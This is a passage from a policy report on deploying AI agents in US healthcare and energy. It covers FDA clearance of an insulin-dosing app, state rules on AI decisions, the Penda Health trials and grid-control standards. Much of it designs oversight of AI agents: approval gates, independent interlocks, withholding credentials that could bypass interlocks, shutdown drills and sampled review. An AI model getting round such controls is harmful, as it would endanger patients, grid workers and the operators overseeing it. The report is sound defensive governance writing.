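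The criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. It doesn't measure whether doctors review the software's suggestions, so staff at a hospital that buys exempt software can still accept every suggestion without reading it.

An agent that carries out a treatment decision loses this exemption, which covers only recommendations. For example, the statute leaves raising a patient's dose in the prescribing system to the clinician. An agent that prepares the order for the clinician to sign may still qualify, provided the clinician can see why it chose that dose. An approval gate that shows only "increase to 20 units" would not explain the choice.

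### A cleared insulin agent and its future changes

The FDA cleared UpDoc, an agent-like product, on 23 December 2025. The law firm Steptoe reports that UpDoc's developer calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models. Adults with type 2 diabetes report their glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app tells them how much insulin to take.

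UpDoc's language model only conducts the conversation. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose, and a fixed algorithm applies that rule. The FDA (2025) clearance documents also describe a limit on how much the dose can change at once. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. With these limits, UpDoc has medium autonomy.

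After UpDoc's clearance, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts may differ only on what counts as regulated. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model, and the dose calculation doesn't depend on one.

FDA cleared UpDoc because it was substantially equivalent to an older insulin calculator, and the clearance summary lists no clinical study. The company supplied software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely. That evidence is reasonable for a fixed algorithm. But if the conversation software records "two hundred and fifteen" when the patient said "one hundred and fifteen", even a correct algorithm will calculate the dose from the wrong number. A clinic should ask the company how often this happens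 and whether the app reads each number back.

The clearance also covers a predetermined change control plan, which lets a company make certain future changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises companies to describe the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test them, and what effect the changes will have. FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

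UpDoc's plan allows the company to add languages, change how many readings it averages, raise or lower the maximum dose that clinicians can configure, and add mealtime dosing. Every change must pass all the planned tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. Mealtime dosing still seems a big step to approve in advance, because it involves extra calculations and more chances to enter a wrong number.

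If the company departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, it needs a new clearance, and selling the changed product without one breaks federal law. The changes listed in the summary don't include replacing the language model, so the company would have to judge whether a replacement could significantly affect safety. Since patients' numbers pass through the conversation, it should at least test the new model as thoroughly as the old one.

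### FDA's proposals for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no requirements and proposes no policy changes. The comment period ended on 19 October.

FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices ranks software by what it does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: information that doesn't direct the user, information that does, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that FDA doesn't say how much evidence each combination would need,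 or how the ranking fits its existing device classes.

The examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) show that advice can be riskier than action. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks as high risk, even though the software only gives information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Ending advice with "talk to your doctor" also wouldn't make it less directive in FDA's view.

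The FDA suggests testing whether AI agents plan within safe limits, notice when a tool returns an error, and stop to involve a person before taking irreversible actions. Covington notes that the agency proposes no separate framework for agents.

The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before launch tests one frozen version of a product, while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. That is true, but monitoring catches those failures only after they have affected patients. Suppose a device produces 2,000 outputs a day, one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and clinicians review a random 5%. On average, they would see the first serious error after ten days, and by then about 20 patients would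 have received one.

Trading early evidence for monitoring therefore makes sense when a clinic can correct the mistakes, such as a badly worded care plan, but not for stroke treatment. Lenz also doubts that the agency would make this trade, because it has been reluctant to make similar ones before.

### Who may make the decision

FDA clearance doesn't authorise software to practise medicine. States license clinicians and define what only they may do, and the law firm McGuireWoods expects those rules to keep clinical AI in a supporting role. Utah has made an exception for its prescribing pilots through temporary waivers.

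One of the clearest rules for insurers is California's SB 1120, which since January 2025 has barred health plans from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional must make those decisions after considering the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation. Insurers can still automate approvals, so an agent could approve a knee scan immediately but would have to pass a likely refusal to a licensed professional. This is sensible because wrongly refusing care can harm a patient's health, which is more serious than the money lost on a wrong approval.

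The law would achieve little if the person only signed off on the software's decisions. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that software flagged for refusal. That is too little time to consider a patient's history, though Cigna disputed the report.

Other state laws affect clinics' own agents. In California, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must say so and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Illinois bars AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care. A hospital group that works in several states must either follow the strictest rule everywhere or use software that applies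 the right one for each patient.

### Access to patient records

Prakash and colleagues point out that HIPAA's requirements on access, audit, data integrity and secure transmission apply to systems that handle patient data. Hospitals must give each user a unique identifier and record and examine activity in those systems. The simplest way to comply is to give each agent its own login.

HIPAA also requires hospitals to limit most uses of patient data to the minimum necessary. The limit doesn't apply when one provider sends records to another for treatment, and a hospital's policy can let a treating doctor see the whole chart. But the same access would be hard to justify for an agent that books appointments. If a hospital holds 300,000 records and sees 200 patients a day, limiting the agent to the records of that day's patients would greatly reduce what an attacker could obtain through it.

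An outside company that handles patient data for a hospital generally needs a contract, called a business associate agreement, that restricts what it may do with the data. The hospital should check that the agreement also covers the company that supplies the underlying model, and check whether either company may use the data for training.

### Recommendations for hospitals

FDA regulates products, not how well a hospital runs them. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group of health systems and technology companies, addressed that side in September 2025 with joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. It has seven elements:

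- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continuing quality monitoring
- voluntary, blinded reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

The guidance is voluntary and isn't a condition of accreditation. It covers AI in general, so a hospital has to work out what monitoring should involve for an agent that takes actions.

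The same seven elements apply to hospitals with few resources, but these hospitals can scale their monitoring to the risk and to how close the tool is to decisions about patients. They can also ask vendors for test results and put monitoring duties in the contract. A rural hospital could have its existing patient-safety committee approve agents, buy only products that come with local test results, and check outputs for an hour a week. But it can't delegate the response to a failure. It needs someone at the hospital who can switch the agent off at night, because a vendor's monitoring report the next morning would come too late for patients treated in the meantime.

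Shared reporting may be the most useful element for small hospitals. A clinic that sees one strange error can't tell whether it was bad luck, but 50 clinics with the same product can find out by pooling their reports.

### Evidence from Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has produced some of the best field evidence on clinical AI under oversight. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the work of clinical officers but takes no action itself. The officers have three years of academic training and a year's internship, and they see patients on their own. When an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis, a language model reviews it. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark offers optional advice, and a red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

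*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with and without a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. The reported figures imply that about 55% of the rated visits without AI involved a treatment error, so the physicians must have counted many lapses that did little harm. On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, but the difference was not significant. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI or for Penda, which runs the clinics.

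Much of Penda's work went into deciding when the tool should interrupt clinicians. Clinicians had to request advice from an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. In tests of the automatic version, acknowledging one red alert could set off another, so Penda changed the trigger. It also stopped issuing red alerts for minor gaps in a patient's history. During the study, the share of visits whose first result was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid triggering red alerts.

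In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show that the tool improved patients' health.

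In the trial, the AI tool improved records. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had the tool. But the tool is designed to prompt for those things, and the trial found no improvement in antibiotic prescribing or in diagnosing high blood pressure. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the AI.

Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician who credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Missing such a defect might not have caused a treatment failure within 14 days.

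Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinicians' choice justified in only 28.4%.

This suggests that an agent that simply carried out the advice would have done better than the clinicians, although the comparison isn't quite fair because software can't take a missing temperature or persuade a patient to have a test. 42 unsafe or inappropriate actions per 1,000 would also be far too many for treatment without review. Still, the main problem at Penda was that clinicians ignored good advice, whereas the experiments on automation bias mostly found people accepting bad advice. A hospital needs to measure both. Newer models are considerably stronger than GPT-4o and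 would probably make fewer mistakes, but that alone wouldn't make busy clinicians act on their advice.

### Three agents under the rules

The table applies these rules to three hypothetical agents at a US clinic. The autonomy levels are judgements that assume the clinic can operate the controls.

| Agent | Likely device status | Autonomy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts visit notes | Not a device if it only summarises | Low | The clinician edits and signs each note |
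| Schedules and prepares refills | Scheduling is not a device function; judging a refill may be | Medium | The agent books within limits; a clinician approves refills |
| Changes an insulin dose | Device | Medium | A clinician sets the plan; a fixed algorithm applies it |

#### Drafting notes

The notes agent listens to a patient's visit and writes a summary for the clinician. It needs access only to that patient's record and does not need the ability to sign or send anything. If its maker also had it diagnose bronchitis from the sound of a cough, it would become a medical device.

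AI scribes may save only a modest amount of time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomised 238 physicians to one of two note-writing products or to their usual methods. One product cut the time spent on notes by about 10% compared with usual methods, and the other made no significant difference. A clinic is unlikely to save much more than 10% if its clinicians read the drafts properly.

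Someone should also compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits, where patients have agreed to this, because a reviewer can't tell from the note alone that an allergy was left out. If 5% of notes have a serious error, checking 20 a week gives a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first week and 98% within four weeks. A small clinic can manage this, so the notes agent is the most realistic of the three for an organisation with low governance maturity.

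#### Scheduling and refills

The second agent can book and move routine appointments by itself, but software should stop it from cancelling an urgent visit or moving more than, say, 30 appointments an hour. If a patient mentions chest pain while booking, the agent should immediately pass her to a nurse instead of offering a later appointment.

For refills, the agent can gather the patient's medication list, allergies and latest test results and prepare the renewal. A clinician then approves it, unless a state programme allows otherwise. Controlled drugs such as opioids need stricter oversight because federal rules require prescribers to sign electronic prescriptions for them using their own two-factor credentials, which the clinic must never give to an agent.

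Waiting for approval can also harm patients. Someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets on Friday shouldn't have to wait until Tuesday, so the clinic needs a deadline after which this agent's unanswered requests go to another clinician instead of expiring.

#### Changing a dose

The insulin agent could work the way UpDoc does. A clinician chooses the targets and limits, ordinary software calculates each dose, and the language model sets none of these numbers. The app should read back every glucose value before using it. Anything the plan doesn't cover, such as a new drug or a pregnancy, goes to the clinician.

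An agent that adjusts treatment may help patients more than a tool that only advises. In a 2023 trial by Nayak and colleagues, patients with a voice assistant that adjusted their insulin under a clinician's protocol reached their best dose in a median of 15 days. Most patients in the comparison group hadn't reached theirs when the trial ended after eight weeks. But the trial had only 32 patients, far too few to reveal a rare and dangerous mistake.

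The clinic also needs staff to help patients who trigger a lock. If 500 patients use the agent and 2% of them trigger a lock each day, ten people a day need help, some of them at night. At 15 minutes each, that takes two and a half hours. Each patient needs written instructions for what insulin to inject when the app is locked or offline.

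## Energy

An energy company's software opens circuit breakers, closes valves and changes the output of power stations, so a wrong action can injure workers or damage equipment that takes months to replace. Faults can also spread far beyond the company's customers. On 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of Spain and Portugal collapsed about half a minute after the first large loss of generation in southern Spain. Investigators blamed voltage problems, not AI, but a person who needs 90 seconds to review a request could not have approved any action in time.

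Stopping an agent is also harder on a power grid than at a bank. If a bank suspends its payments agent, the money stays where it is, but a grid's supply has to match demand at every moment, so something else must take over immediately. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, warns in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) that an inappropriate shutdown could itself cause a cascade of failures.

### Business systems and operational technology

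Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as substation controllers and the screens operators use to run a grid. Business systems handle work such as billing, contracts and maintenance records.

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies use a common scheme called the Purdue Model to explain where AI fits. Levels 0 to 3 run from sensors up to the supervision of a whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are business networks. Predictive models typically work in the lower levels, while language models typically work in the business levels, sometimes using data exported from the equipment below.

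An agent with the same model and level of autonomy can be acceptable on a business network and far too dangerous in operational technology (OT), because its authority and the consequences of a mistake differ. For example, an agent might read sensor data and conclude that a transformer is about to fail. On the business network, it can create a work order, and a mistake wastes a few hours of an engineer's time. With a login to the control system, it could disconnect the transformer and push its load onto the neighbouring ones.

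CISA advises companies to compare false alarms with true ones. If ten of a company's 1,000 transformers will fail within a month, a good tool might flag nine of them and wrongly flag 2% of the rest, or about 20. It is reasonable to inspect 29 transformers to catch nine failures, but not to disconnect 20 healthy ones.

CISA also recommends pushing data out of the OT network instead of letting AI systems connect to the network to retrieve it. The agent then works on a copy and has no route back to the equipment.

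The boundary is less clear than the levels suggest, because some business systems can switch physical equipment. A supplier's billing agent that can disconnect smart meters could cut off a customer who depends on a ventilator. An agent that schedules car charging for 100,000 homes, at 7 kW each, controls 700 MW, as much as a large power station. British rules require home chargers to add a random delay, by default up to ten minutes, so that they don't all switch at once. With the default delay, the 700 MW would change at about 70 MW a minute, though the rules allow exceptions. An energy company should therefore classify an agent by what it can switch on or off, whichever network it runs on.

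### How much time each decision allows

Protective relays detect short circuits and isolate them by opening circuit breakers. Automatic generation control adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to keep supply and demand in balance. Operators and market software decide which power stations should run over the next few minutes, and planners prepare for the following day.

| Layer | Typical time | What decides | Can a person approve each action? |
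|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | About 0.1 seconds | Fixed logic in the substation | No |
| Automatic generation control | 2 to 6 seconds | A fixed control program | No, but operators can suspend it |
| Operator dispatch | 5 to 30 minutes | Operators with optimisation software | Usually |
| Day-ahead planning | Hours | Planners and market software | Yes |

Rules set some of these times. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, requires data used to balance supply and demand to be collected at least every six seconds. It gives operators at most 30 minutes to correct the overloads most likely to cause cascading outages. US wholesale markets usually dispatch power stations every five minutes.

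A control program that sends a signal every four seconds sends 21,600 a day, so people can only set its limits and monitor it.

Operators can have enough time to intervene in a grid emergency even when they have only minutes. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) reports that demand reached 69 GW during the Texas freeze of February 2021, compared with a typical winter peak of 57 GW. As power stations failed, the grid's frequency dropped from 60 hertz to just above 59.3 and stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many more power stations would have disconnected to avoid damage. Operators prevented this by ordering utilities to cut off customers. If the frequency had dropped slightly further, relays would have started cutting off customers automatically.

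A language model is unsuitable for the fastest layer partly because it responds too slowly and its response time varies. Faster models might solve that problem, but they would still be hard to test. An engineer can test a relay by injecting a known current and checking that the relay trips on time, but Ofgem says AI systems can be neither fully tested nor completely explained. CISA also notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models' answers. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, advises against using AI to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety levels.

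Fixed logic can be wrong too. In the North American blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people, relays responded to heavy loads as if they were short circuits and disconnected lines that had no fault, which helped the blackout spread. NERC later made stricter relay settings mandatory, and engineers could test the corrected settings one relay at a time. It would be much harder to show that a language model had stopped making a similar mistake. AI can still help engineers calculate relay settings, as long as they test the results before loading them.

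### Mandatory standards in North America

NERC's standards are binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and a violation can cost more than $1 million a day. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the cyber security of systems that run the high-voltage grid. According to a post on Energy Central, the CIP standards contain nothing for or against AI, because NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI was important. They still apply to any agent that connects to a covered system.

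FERC's staff published lessons from their latest CIP audits on 13 October 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that the CIP standards cover. (FERC, like the OCC, calls AI "super intelligence".) Companies generally controlled the tools' access, but in different ways. The relevant standard, CIP-004-7, requires companies to authorise access to covered systems and to sensitive information about them, and to revoke that access when it is no longer needed.

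The auditors also found affiliates and outside companies controlling several operators' power stations from one place. Each operator had rated its own systems as low-impact, but together they met the criteria for medium impact, which brings stricter requirements. Agents could make this mistake more common. If 20 owners each let the same agent run a 100 MW battery, the agent controls 2,000 MW, which is above the 1,500 MW at which a control centre for generation becomes medium-impact.

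CIP-010 requires companies to track changes to a system's baseline, such as its operating system and installed software. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can update a model and change how a tool behaves without altering that baseline. A company should record the model version and review the tool's access again when the version changes.

The standards also make it difficult to use the strongest models in a control room, because most run in their developers' clouds. Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned* quotes FERC's view that companies with covered systems in the cloud are unlikely to be able to demonstrate compliance. A utility could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, but that model would probably be less capable.

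NERC's standards are changing, though not specifically to accommodate agents. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised CIP standards that let companies use virtualisation, which runs several separate systems on shared hardware. In August it approved CIP-015-2, which covers monitoring traffic inside protected networks, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*. This monitoring could help a utility notice an agent contacting equipment it has no reason to use.

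A separate NERC standard requires companies to staff real-time operating positions on the high-voltage grid with certified system operators. The operators don't have to approve every automatic action, so automatic generation control is allowed. But if an agent made the decisions that belong to the operator, the company would struggle to show that a certified person was doing the job. NERC has not settled this question. It has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association has summarised, but the paper creates no obligations.

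### Guidance on AI near physical equipment

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to make sure that control can revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

CISA does not rule out active control. Where AI changes control logic, it suggests requiring a person to decide when the system crosses a safety threshold, other sensors disagree or the equipment changes state. This seems workable for a slow process, such as adjusting a boiler's temperature over an hour, but it does little for a fault that develops in seconds.

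The later guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is stricter. It recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and few actions in a control room would qualify.

Ofgem published the second edition of its AI guidance on 13 May 2026. The guidance describes good practice, but energy companies' licence conditions, such as the duty to treat consumers fairly, are binding whether or not a company uses AI. Ofgem expects much of a system's reliability to come from the parts surrounding the AI, because the AI's own reliability is hard to determine. For example, a company could check the AI's output against a digital twin, a simulated copy of the equipment, and use conventional safety systems to keep the equipment in a safe state.

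Participants in a workshop described in Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) agreed that AI should support investment decisions but people should make them. Their view is not Ofgem policy, and deciding where to build a substation is very different from running one. Ofgem may add to its guidance, since in June it asked companies how they check that their AI is safe and effective, according to SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for input on AI* (2026).

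In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out four levels of autonomy in its strategic plan for AI. At the first two, AI assists or augments a person's decision. At the third, AI decides under human supervision, and at the fourth it decides without human intervention. The commission expected to scrutinise higher levels more closely. In 2024 the British, Canadian and US nuclear regulators published a joint paper that offers non-binding principles for developing AI for nuclear uses.

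US rules have long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a nuclear reactor's controls, so the first uses of generative AI at nuclear plants are modest. The utility PG&E installed a system at Diablo Canyon in California that searches the plant's technical documents. The system runs on site and has low autonomy.

### What energy companies let AI do

Most publicly described uses on the grid also have low autonomy. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, software that uses generative AI to analyse reports of planned outages. Operators used to search these reports by hand, and they still decide which equipment can be out of service. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools that give recommendations to the operators of the Texas grid. NREL, a US national laboratory, has designed eGridGPT, an assistant that would simulate possible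 actions before suggesting one to an operator.

Sorting alarms is another plausible job for an assistant, since Kroposki notes that even ordinary weather can set off many of them. The danger is that the assistant might leave one out. In 2003, an Ohio utility's alarm software failed without its operators realising, and they didn't understand how serious the situation was until too late. An assistant should therefore rank alarms without hiding any, and a separate program should check that the assistant is still running.

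Interconnection studies, which test whether the grid can take a new power station, offer larger time savings. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, tried software from Pearl Street Technologies that reproduced part of an earlier study in ten days. The original study had taken nearly two years. That comparison is probably too generous, because a real study also involves waiting for developers and correcting their data. The software relies mainly on automated grid simulation, not a language model. Another operator, the Southwest Power Pool, announced a project with Hitachi that aims to cut study times by 80%. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, is developing its own application to automate planning studies (EPRI, 2026).

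These studies suit AI because engineers have weeks to check the results and nothing on the grid changes in the meantime. A mistake can still be expensive if it leads to a new line that nobody needed. Published figures mostly cover speed, so a company should measure errors itself by running the software on old studies and comparing its answers with the original ones.

### An agent for switching operations

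Three identical power lines each carry 400 MW to a city, and each can safely carry 700 MW. Before a crew can repair one of them, someone has to open the circuit breakers at both ends, isolate the line with disconnect switches and connect it to earth, in that order. The breakers have to open first because opening a disconnect switch while current is flowing can create an arc that kills anyone nearby.

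#### Recommending the steps

An agent could read the repair request the day before and draft the sequence. With line A out, lines B and C would carry 600 MW each, which is within their limits, so the plan looks safe.

But grid operators also have to prepare for the next failure. If line B then failed, line C would have to carry all 1,200 MW, 71% more than its limit, and could fail as well. The repair is safe only when the total is 700 MW or less, perhaps at night or after power stations inside the city increase their output.

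An operator could easily miss this in a well-written recommendation, because every number in it is below the limit. The utility's ordinary simulation software should therefore test each possible next failure and show the results beside the agent's draft. The operator should repeat the test on live data just before switching, since another line may have failed overnight.

At low autonomy, the agent needs only an exported copy of the grid's data, and a certified operator gives every command. This is suitable for a utility that has measured how often its operators catch errors in the agent's drafts.

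#### Carrying them out

If the agent can send the commands to the breakers itself, its drafts are no worse than before, but a mistake takes effect within a second. Medium autonomy seems to be the highest defensible level. An operator would approve the complete plan, and software outside the model would reject any command that wasn't in it. The software would send one command at a time and continue only when a separate measurement confirmed that the breaker had opened. If the total flow rose above 700 MW before line A was out, the software would stop.

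The agent probably does not need this authority. A simple program can carry out an approved sequence just as well, and its behaviour is much easier to test. Many utilities already use fixed automation to find a fault on a local circuit, isolate it and restore power to everyone else. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that this had reduced the number of customers interrupted by up to 45%. It would be better for the agent to draft the plan, the operator to approve it and a fixed program to execute it.

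The best argument for letting the agent act is that fixed programs can't handle every situation. After a severe storm, a utility may have hundreds of faults and no prepared plan that fits them. An agent could adapt, and every hour saved matters to people without power. But storm damage to sensors also makes the simulation less reliable, and crews are working on lines all over the area. Until there is good evidence from such conditions, it makes more sense to have the agent draft plans, which it can do faster than people, and let operators decide.

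The law might not prevent a utility from going further. NERC's standards mostly cover equipment at 100 kilovolts or more, so they generally don't apply to the circuits that serve a neighbourhood. In the EU, the AI Act's electricity category could cover the agent if it counts as a safety component.

### Simulation, interlocks and drills

Any agent whose output can lead to a physical action needs some controls that a bank's agent doesn't, such as simulating the action first. If the simulation fails to finish, or uses data more than a few minutes old, the action should not go ahead. A wrong plan can still pass the simulation if its model of the grid is inaccurate, for example if it shows a switch as closed when someone has opened it by hand.

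An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action, such as closing an earthing switch while the line is live. It has to be independent of the agent. Suppose the agent orders a dangerous step once in 1,000 operations, and the interlock fails to block one in 1,000 of those steps. If the failures are unrelated, a dangerous step gets through about once in a million operations. But if the agent and the interlock rely on the same voltage sensor, and the sensor wrongly shows a live line as dead once in 10,000 operations, the risk could be about 100 times higher.

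The agent should also have no credentials that let it change or bypass an interlock. Crews should keep using their own padlocks and test a line for voltage before touching it, whatever the agent or control room staff tell them.

Utility staff need to practise operating equipment by hand because they may have to do so if an AI agent goes wrong. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by sending staff to the substations to close the breakers by hand.

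NERC requires grid control centres to test their backup arrangements every year, including at least two continuous hours of backup operation. That test doesn't have to involve working without AI, so a utility should add shifts in which operators plan switching without the agent. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as other sensors and what they can see or hear themselves.

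The drill should include travel to the substations. If a utility has 30 critical substations and ten crews, and each visit takes 40 minutes including the drive, restoring all of them takes two hours. If a mobile-phone network's backup batteries last only one hour, the utility needs more crews or has to start with the substations that supply the network.
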